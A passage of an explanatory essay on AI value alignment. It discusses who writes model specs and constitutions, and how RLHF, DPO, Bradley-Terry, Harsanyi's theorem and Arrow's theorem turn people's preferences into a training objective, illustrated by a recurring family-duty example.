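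That is a fairly high level of agreement, but the figure depends on the AI model's reading of an often vague document. OpenAI notes that this model had learned from data on human preferences. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Researchers and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers sometimes noticed things the system missed. For one conversation, they inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to adopt proposals that affected the higher levels of the Spec. They also considered risks that a person ranking single replies would not see, such as a more permissive rule making mass political manipulation easier.

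Such a review is reasonable because a rule that looks harmless in one conversation may do damage across a hundred million. But this meant that OpenAI made the decisions, using evidence from the public. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the work. A simple improvement would be to show the same people the new wording and publish how many still agreed.

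### Who wrote the documents now in use

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current document, credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts. The other contributors include several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour and is the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants Claude to be.

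Anthropic consulted outsiders. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named external reviewers. Two were Catholic clergy, one a pastor in Los Altos, California, and the other an Irish bishop trained in moral theology. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law and psychology, and Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* reports that Anthropic has also consulted theologians and ethicists about Claude's behaviour. These people may well notice moral problems that 1,000 survey respondents would miss, but nobody elected them and they can only advise.

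In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also name Claude's principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. In the grandmother case, the user is a principal, but the mother and the grandmother are not. Their needs can still count, because Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about a user's deeper interests and about humanity as a whole. But the mother, who will probably never know that her child asked, cannot instruct Claude to give her wish more weight.

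*Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, objects that the document leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommends anchoring them in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments rather than a company negotiated the Declaration, and people can cite it against a company. However, it would not decide between A and B. It gives the user a right to leave the country and to choose a job freely, and the grandmother a right to security in old age, without specifying whether her family or the state must provide it.

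*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use and public feedback. OpenAI reorganised the spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, but OpenAI sets firm boundaries on it.

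Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027, which leaves some time for criticism to affect the text. All three companies publish their documents, and each decides what its own contains.

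### Whose interests count

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks most of the problem lies in deciding whose judgments are collected and who writes the rules. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party delegates a task to another who may not carry it out as wished. An AI system can fail because its objective is wrong or because people cannot see what it is doing. But even a system with a perfectly specified objective, whose behavior people can fully see, can serve one group at another's expense. On this view, it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom.

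LaCroix divides the people concerned into shareholders, who build, sell, regulate or use a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The groups overlap, but he expects the most serious failures where they do not. His example is predictive policing, in which software sends officers to places with many past arrests. The police department may get exactly what it ordered, while more patrols lead to more arrests of residents, which lead to still more patrols. The residents also have the least power to correct the data. In the grandmother case, the user is a shareholder in this sense and the two women are stakeholders.

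The category of shareholders is rather too broad. It groups someone who types a question into Claude with the company that owns Claude, although the user has almost no influence on the company's rules. LaCroix's main point still holds, because it concerns authority: who chose the objective, who had no part in the choice, who can inspect the system, and who can stop it. These are questions about institutions, and better training methods will not answer them. He suggests public consultation, representation for affected groups, independent audits, and ways to contest a decision.

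People who disagree about values could still accept a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix thinks this would help with conflicts over authority, but he doubts that any real procedure would be entirely fair, because people with more expertise and information will have more influence over it. Even if a vote is fair, engineers may specify the resulting objective badly. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many legitimate centres of oversight to one, so that a community could adapt a system to its own idea of a good life. That would reduce the power of any one company, but someone would still have to decide which communities get their own centre.

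LaCroix also argues that "human values" shared by everyone would be too abstract to guide a machine, because people want conflicting things. OpenAI's 80 per cent agreement is weak evidence against this, because participants were choosing between four finished replies and could agree on one for different reasons. The remaining disagreements were about politics and sex, where one would expect values to differ most.

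### People who are in no sample

The grandmother is unlikely to appear in any of these datasets. The projects recruited through online panels and platforms, which exclude people without internet access and favour those with the time, eyesight and inclination to compare chatbots. PRISM and OpenAI's survey also required English. Kirk and colleagues admitted only adults, and the youngest group in the HUMAINE study starts at 18, although children use AI systems and will live with the consequences longest. People not yet born cannot answer at all. Some Indigenous traditions would also count ancestors and non-human beings among those left out.

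The remedy depends on why someone is missing. People without internet access can speak for themselves if a builder pays interviewers to visit them and ask questions in their own language. The World Values Survey has long relied largely on face-to-face interviews. These cost more per answer than recruiting through Prolific, but a few hundred might teach a builder more than another 20,000 online participants from Britain and the United States. A builder can also give some answers extra weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggested doing this for annotators from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. By the same reasoning, the answers of older people who depend on their families should count for more when the subject is their care.

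Older children can take part directly, with consent and suitable questions. Infants and future people need someone to represent them, which raises LaCroix's question again, because whoever appoints the representative also has power over what the representative will say. A parent, a teacher and a children's rights lawyer could give different accounts of what a child needs from an assistant. A builder could appoint several representatives with different backgrounds, publish their objections, and require a written answer to each one before anyone approves the document. For people who cannot be consulted, firm protections make more sense than guesses about their preferences. Nobody knows what someone born in 2090 will want from an assistant, but they will probably want to be able to change the rules they inherit.

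## Inferring preferences from people's choices

Clicking on one reply instead of another and deciding to stay at home are both evidence of what a person wants, but neither is a number that a machine can maximise. To turn choices into numbers, a builder needs a theory of how people choose. The usual theories are one-line formulas, and they limit what a system can learn from anyone, however carefully the builder selected the people.

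### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward*, a number for each situation or action, and the machine looks for behaviour that gets as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

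Suppose a system observes a user who visits their grandmother every Sunday and turns down two jobs abroad. A high reward for time with the grandmother would explain this, but so would a reward of zero for everything. If every action earns zero, no other choices would have earned more, so the user's actual choices count as optimal. This is true of any behaviour, which is why zero is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

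Ng and Russell's remedy was to look for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which gives no margin. But the engineers chose to prefer a wide margin, and how the user spends Sundays doesn't imply that preference.

People also make mistakes, so their behaviour is rarely optimal. Researchers often allow for this with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of imperfect choice in the field:

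P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the expected utility of making it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β = 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option.

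If taking the job has a utility of 7 and staying has 4, a person with β = 1 takes the job about 95 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 0.1 takes it about 57 per cent of the time. Utilities of 3.5 and 2 with β = 2 predict the same choices as 7 and 4 with β = 1. A system given only the choices therefore cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weaker ones.

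### A game with one human

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) put Russell's assistance game into mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They saw two problems with the older method, inverse reinforcement learning. It could lead a robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning to want coffee itself, when the robot should only learn that the person wants it. It also assumes that people act as if no robot were there, although a person who wants help has good reason to explain and demonstrate things.

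In their version, a quantity θ stands for what the human wants, and only the human knows it. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ, the state of the world and what each player does.

In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A human whose θ is 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips, so working alone she would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two paperclips, a robot that initially considers every θ equally likely, and assumes she chose as she would alone, will conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its best guess will be 0.75, and it will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on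 her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The researchers conclude that designers should expect people to depart from what would be best if they were working alone, in order to teach the robot.

The standard game has one human with one set of preferences, θ. If that human is the user with the job offer, the mother and the grandmother are part of the state of the world, and their welfare counts only as much as the user's θ includes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a group of humans with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

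In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that when a robot serves several people, they may have reason to mislead it. For example, a mother who wants her child at home might exaggerate the grandmother's frailty. In a follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people's work reveals their true preferences if they have to earn enough of the reward themselves. A mother who spends every evening with the grandmother, for instance, gives better evidence of her concern than one who only tells the robot about it.

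### From comparisons to scores

Most developers of AI assistants ask people to compare things rather than observing how they live. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that such comparisons could train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. The system repeatedly picked two clips of its own behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked a person which was better. One neural network learned to predict the answers by scoring the clips, and a second learned to behave in ways that scored well. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

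*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually train a language model on examples of good replies before they collect any comparisons. In the last phase of RLHF, they train the assistant to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The reward model rests on the choice formula above, applied to two options, with β absorbed into the scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then

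P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, works much like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose annotators judge the two replies to the grandmother question 100 times and choose A 60 times. Training adjusts the scores to make these results as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means predicting that annotators choose A 60 per cent of the time, so the gap r_A − r_B must be ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.41 and 0 predict the same choices as 10.41 and 10. A real reward model scores many thousands of replies with one network, so its gap for this pair will also depend on how annotators judged similar replies.

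Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choice percentages for every pair, ideal training will find those percentages. Otherwise, it finds the closest fit. For example, if A beats B by 60 to 40 and B beats a third reply C by 60 to 40, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, so the model has to predict that A beats C 69 times in 100. If annotators instead prefer C to A by 60 to 40, no scores can reproduce all three results. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three replies the same score, as though annotators had no preference among them.

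### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the separate reward model. For any reward r, the ideal result of the last phase of RLHF is a model that gives each reply with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Read backwards, this means that a developer can calculate the reward from how much more likely a reply has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the assistant on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, is simpler and more stable than RLHF, but it uses the same theory of choice.

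The expression also shows how training can exaggerate a modest majority. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.41 produces a model that gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. With λ = 0.1, the same gap produces an ideal model that gives A about 58 times as often as B, or 98 per cent of the time. Actual training may not reach this ideal, but a developer who sets a weak penalty can produce a model that nearly always gives the answer that only 60 per cent of annotators preferred.

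### What a 60–40 result can mean

One annotator might judge the pair on 100 separate days, waver, and pick A on 60 of them. Alternatively, 100 annotators might each judge it once, with 60 firmly believing that the user should decide for themselves and 40 firmly believing that family duty comes first. In both cases, A gets 60 wins and the learned gap is 0.41. The Bradley–Terry model attributes all variation in the answers to chance, so it treats the convictions of the 40 as noise, just like one person's hesitation.

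Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of the same data can avoid this. If the answers are anonymous and annotators must pick a side, researchers can learn the average leaning from the data but nothing about its source. The paper also covers people who cannot compare the options and pick one only because the form requires it. The following figures apply its formulas to the grandmother case.

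| 100 annotators | Wins for A | Learned gap | Chance that someone asked twice answers differently | "Can't say" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waver, choosing A 60% of the time | 60 | 0.41 | 48% | 0 |
| 60 firmly prefer A, 40 firmly prefer B | 60 | 0.41 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 firmly prefer A, 80 cannot compare them and toss a coin | 60 | 0.41 | 40% | 80 |

The last two columns contain the remedy. Asking people the same question twice separates those who waver from those with settled views, and a "can't say" button identifies those who would otherwise pick at random. If everyone wavers, either reply will probably do. If people are firmly split, a builder has reason to give different users different replies. If many people choose "can't say", the builder has reason to find out more before giving any reply.

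Saravanan and colleagues tested these ideas only on simulated data. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make undecided people look certain. A consistent difference between annotators may also have little to do with values, since some people always prefer the shorter reply. Still, both remedies are cheap compared with collecting a new dataset. Christiano and colleagues already let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. They recorded ties as half a vote for each clip but left the incomparable pairs out of the database.

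### What the formula assumes about the chooser

Someone who behaved exactly as the formula predicts would be an unusual person in several ways:

- Their preferences would be separate from other people's. A user who wants whatever she and her mother can agree on has no fixed score for either option until they have talked.
- They would be consistent, with the same scores behind every answer, whatever the day or the other replies on offer.
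- Their preferences would be complete. Every pair of options would have a gap between them, even if the gap was zero.
- They could compare everything on one scale, so that enough salary would make up for any amount of absence from the grandmother.
- They would not care who was asking. They would give a technology company the same answer as their mother.

Consistency fails even in simple cases. Suppose the builder adds a lightly reworded copy of A and asks annotators to choose among all three replies. The formula keeps the ratio of A to B at 60 to 40 and gives the copy the same share as A, so B's predicted share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. But the 40 people who thought family duty came first would still choose B. The prediction is wrong because the formula has a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what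 else is available. This property does not suit choices that include near-copies, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among the formula's attractions.

Assuming that preferences are complete means mistakenly treating options a person can't compare as equal. Suppose a user is torn between taking a job and staying for their grandmother. If the two options were exactly equal for the user, an extra €50 a month would make the job better. But someone facing this choice will usually still be torn after hearing about the €50.

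Engineers can use the formula without believing any of this about people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well, and it plainly does for backflips. Engineers can also relax some of the assumptions, for instance by including the user's circumstances in the prompt so that the scores can change with them. The approximation is worst when people decide together, act differently in front of different people, or refuse to trade one thing for another. The grandmother case may involve all three.

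### Telling goals from mistakes

If the wavering annotator really prefers A, the 40 choices of B were mistakes. The formula classifies them that way because B had the lower score. But could a system learn from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and lapses. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. If the user turns down the job, all of these explanations fit:

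- The user wants the grandmother to be well looked after, and acts sensibly.
- The user wants the job, but guilt has clouded their judgment.
- The user wants nothing in particular and stays out of habit.
- The user wants the grandmother to be neglected, and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Observing more of a person's choices will not reveal which explanation of them is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then the explanations fit the person's behavior equally well.

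Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not work here either. An explanation in which a person wants nothing and just behaves in a certain way only has to describe the behaviour. The perverse explanation reverses both the person's goal and how they pursue it. It is about as simple as the sensible one, and the two reversals cancel out to give the same behaviour. A realistic account has to include the person's particular biases and how strong each one is, so it is likely to be longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this last point, and their proofs require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but neither qualification makes simplicity a promising way to recover goals.

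Inferring preferences also requires what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People rely on these constantly and often agree, which is why nobody takes the perverse explanation seriously. Developers rely on them too. Christiano and colleagues made an assumption that few would object to when they allowed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

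Guilt is much more contentious. An observer who thinks that guilt distorts judgment will discount it and infer that the user wants the job. Another may think that the user feels guilty because leaving would be wrong, and will infer that the user wants to stay. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour and related them to "contrasting cultural conceptions of the person". If judgments of irrationality also depend on such conceptions, a builder who decides which choices to treat as errors is relying on some idea of what a person is, stated or not. People within one culture can disagree too. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

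Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more specific assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A system that assumes this will give more weight to a decision made after long thought than to one made in a hurry. It would reject the perverse explanation, and it would rightly doubt an acceptance email that the user sent at two in the morning. The assumption is less helpful with guilt, because a user may still feel guilty after a month of thought, and the length of the deliberation does not show whether the guilt is a bias or a reason.

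A builder can also ask the user. This assumes that people generally know what they want and report it honestly, which is reasonable. Asking also gives the user some say over which of their own choices were mistakes.

### Modelling annotators separately

A builder who records which annotator gave each answer can fit a separate model to each person. Many older methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes several, including one that in effect mixes a set of scores with its exact negative to allow for reversed answers. Reliability estimates help catch people who click carelessly or misread the instructions. But if most annotators prefer A, someone who consistently chooses B out of conviction can look unreliable. In tests reported in *NUTMEG* (2025), traditional models got worse at identifying a minority's true answers as the minority disagreed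 with the majority more often, but stayed accurate for the majority. NUTMEG's own model estimates competence but keeps the answers of different groups apart, so someone has to decide on the groups beforehand.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes newer models that treat disagreement as systematic variation between annotators, with no single true answer behind it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains one method for reward models, LoRe, which learns a small set of reward functions that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person. If one function happened to track warmth and another brevity, an annotator's weights would show how much each mattered to that person. A new user needs only a few weights, so in theory a few comparisons should be enough to estimate them.

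LoRe's published accuracy was much too high. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored each preferred reply as ordinary text but each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the general-purpose reward model that LoRe started from.

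Eldagla and colleagues then built a method that divides each annotator's weights into a part shared with everyone and a personal part. They applied it to two datasets that identify their annotators, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the method predicted about 67 per cent of choices, against 64 per cent for the general-purpose model. All of the improvement came from the shared part, as removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users with only five comparisons each, adding a personal part reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

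The method can detect personal preferences if they are strong and simple enough. When Eldagla and colleagues assigned opposite preferences to two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method could miss weaker or more complicated differences, and even in an artificial population it matched only about half the users to their own preferences.

Other results on PRISM are similar. *EXACT* (2026) tested a separate reward model for each of ten users, trained on about 20 comparisons per person. Accuracy was between 50 and 59 per cent, depending on the underlying language model, where guessing would give 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, had more success modelling how each person uses a rating scale. Some people give 80 out of 100 to anything decent, while others rarely go above 50. Adjusting for these habits reduced the error in predicting PRISM ratings by 8.6 per cent. But the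 adjustment almost never changes which reply a person is predicted to prefer, so it would not help identify who prefers B. Raj also checked whether demographic information could replace the individual adjustments. Of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's baseline scores.

These results don't show that people want much the same thing. Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings in PRISM changed with the raters' region, and Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement when replies expressed different values. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so 20 comparisons may include none about what a grandchild owes a grandmother. The Community Alignment result is harder to explain this way, because the replies were more varied and the typical annotator in the test had made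 225 comparisons. Restricting the test to annotators with 250 or more made no difference. One possible reason is that Eldagla and colleagues represented every reply through an existing reward model, which may preserve general quality better than the qualities people disagree about. A builder who wants to know what a particular user thinks about family duty would probably learn more from ten direct questions about it, with a "can't say" option and room for reasons, than from another 200 comparisons on other subjects.

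## Combining many people's preferences into one objective

Even if a builder knew exactly what each person wanted, an AI system that acts for many people would need a way to combine their wishes. Russell thinks that adding them up can do this without imposing one culture on everybody. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels contrasted the sovereign individual of Western thought with the socially embedded person of Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought, and called the world's cultural sensibilities "incommensurate". In a reply that Gardels published, Russell wrote that a simple AI that maximises the sum of all human utilities "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". If an action affects only Chinese people, the system will follow their supposed communitarian values, and if it affects only Americans, it will follow their supposed individualism. Trade-offs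 are needed only when an action affects both groups and they disagree, and Russell thinks any decision-maker would face those.

A builder who adds people's utilities, though, needs numbers that mean the same thing for different people, and people's choices don't guarantee this.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem from the 1950s. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that a society's objective should be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that the grandmother recovers and a 10 per cent chance that she does not. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a version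 with three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They are complete and transitive. They are also continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in the probabilities never causes a sudden jump in how good a lottery is. Finally, they satisfy *independence*: if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery does not change that.
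2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

It follows that the group's utility must have the form

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight on it, and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking. This is surprising, because none of the conditions mentions addition. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the result to AI, and argues that a builder should not add a separate term for equality, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition that there ought to be one.

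The second condition, independence, is open to an objection about fairness. Suppose two sisters both want to work abroad, one of them has to stay with their grandmother, and the group cares equally about both. Independence then requires the group to regard tossing a coin as no better than telling the older sister to stay. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that the coin is fairer. A defender of independence can reply that unfair treatment is a bad outcome and should lower the older sister's utility, but then the builder has to put a number on unfairness.

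Sen raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem come from people's choices between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. Two people might benefit equally from staying at home but give it different utilities because one of them dislikes risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by imagining a traditional utilitarian who adds up people's welfare and whose judgments about lotteries also satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that the utilities inferred from gambles must then match the welfare numbers, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity that the utilities could fail to match.

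Neither defence supplies the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights may be unequal, which is a weakness for anyone who wants each person to count the same. The difficulty starts with how we measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual method, which is to offer someone a gamble between the best and worst options. Suppose the user ranks the job first, staying second and a nursing home for the grandmother last. If the user finds staying exactly as good as a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the job and a 25 per cent chance of the nursing home, then staying lies three quarters of the way up the scale. But the numbers at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. Staying would be 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The mother could give the same answers as her child to every question about gambles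 and still care far more, or far less, about the outcome.

Harsanyi's weights have no meaning apart from the units used to measure each person's utility. If a builder triples one person's utilities and divides that person's weight by three, the weighted sum stays the same. Mononen proves that weights can become identifiable if the group departs from Harsanyi's axioms, for instance by giving extra priority to whoever is worst off. But identifying them requires knowing the group's preferences, which the builder is still trying to construct.

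### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people judge the two replies to the user with the grandmother. Sixty prefer reply A, which starts from the user's own plans, by 1 unit of utility each. Forty prefer reply B, which starts from family duty, by 3 units each. Choosing A gains its supporters 60 × 1 = 60 units, and choosing B gains its supporters 40 × 3 = 120, so an AI that maximises total utility will choose B.

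If the builder instead trains a reward model on all 100 people's comparisons, and everyone picks their favourite, A comes out ahead by 0.41, the usual gap for a 60–40 split.

Dividing the second group's units by three changes none of their choices, including those between gambles, but B now gains only 40 × 1 = 40 units and the sum favours A. The outcome depends on whether one of their rescaled units counts for more or less than 1.5 of the other group's. Maximising total utility therefore doesn't determine which reply the system will give unless its builder also specifies how the two groups' units compare.

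A builder could put everyone on the same scale by assigning a utility of 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. In this example, A would win again, by 60 to 40. But this method gives someone who slightly prefers A's tone the same weight as someone who would feel ashamed for years after following A's advice. The builder could also ask people how strongly they feel, but some people use the top of every rating scale and others would exaggerate to get their way.

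Comparisons between people are still possible. Nurses decide every day whose pain is worse, and families decide which child needs more help. They look at what each person stands to lose, and others can question their judgment. Harsanyi thought the basis for the weights depended on how much factual information was available about the people concerned. More information would help here, since a builder who learned that the 40 were all carers would have a reason to take their 3 units seriously. But someone has to decide which facts justify a larger weight.

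### A duty without a price

Suppose one of the 40 believes it would be wrong to abandon her grandmother, whatever the reward. She would be delighted to take a job abroad if her aunt took over the care, and is otherwise content to stay. The worst outcome would be leaving her grandmother with nobody to care for her.

Continuity implies that some gamble between her best and worst outcomes is exactly as good, for her, as staying. The chance of the worst outcome could be as small as one in a billion, but it has to be greater than zero. She rejects every such gamble. Her preferences may be complete and transitive, but they violate continuity, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to her. A reader's question under the forum post *why you must maximize expected utility* describes a parallel case, in which someone wants to save lives but will not accept any probability, however small, of people suffering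 endless torture.

A builder might try to represent her view with a very large number. Let the best outcome be worth 1, staying 0, and abandonment −M. If q is the chance of abandonment, the gamble has an expected utility of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × M = 1 − q(1 + M)

which is positive whenever q is below 1/(1 + M). With M = 999,999, the system will conclude that she would accept any chance of abandonment smaller than one in a million. A larger M makes the acceptable chance smaller but never removes it. In a sum with equal weights, a million people who each gained 1 unit would also outweigh her loss. Every finite number gives her duty a price, and her view is that it has none.

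An infinite number is no better, because any gamble with some chance of abandonment would be infinitely bad, and the system would treat a 1 per cent chance the same as a 99 per cent chance. Her preference would also outweigh everyone else's, unless someone had an infinite duty on the other side. A more faithful option is lexicographic utility, which *VNM expected utility theory* discusses under the name of the mathematician Melvin Hausner. It gives each option a list of numbers and compares them in order, like letters in a dictionary. The system would look first at the duty and consider salary only to break ties. This represents her well, but a builder would still need a way to combine her list with those of people who put something else first.

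An economist may doubt that she really holds this view, since she accepts a small risk when she leaves her grandmother alone to go out for milk. That is a good objection if her duty concerns outcomes. But she may mean that she must not exchange her grandmother's care for money, and going out for milk doesn't break that rule. A builder can respect such a rule by excluding the options that break it before comparing the rest, though two people's rules may together exclude every option. RLHF avoids this problem only because it records her refusal as one click on B, just as it would record a mild preference for B's wording.

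### Arrow's theorem

Could a builder avoid numbers and use only rankings? The economist Kenneth Arrow thought this was the only meaningful approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes his remark that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. But rankings cause trouble of their own. Add a reply C, which suggests that the grandmother move abroad too, and suppose three annotators rank the replies as follows:

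| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Three annotators compare replies A, B and C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever reply the builder picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

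The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Arrow showed that changing the voting method does not remove it. He set out five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
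- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least three options and two people, no method satisfies all five conditions. The conditions are value judgments, and a builder may reasonably drop one, so the political scientist William Riker and his followers went too far when they concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, recommends weakening the last condition, so that the group's choice between A and B can depend partly on what people think of C. Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings. A weighted sum of utilities escapes it, but somebody has to set the weights first, and that means comparing one person's utility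 with another's, which Arrow thought meaningless.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

Developers who train a single reward model on many people's comparisons are implicitly using a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data leave out something that affects people's answers, such as who they are, standard preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

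Adding a reply D, a clumsier version of B, shows how this differs from a majority vote. The 60 people who prefer A rank the replies A, B, D, and the other 40 rank them B, D, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

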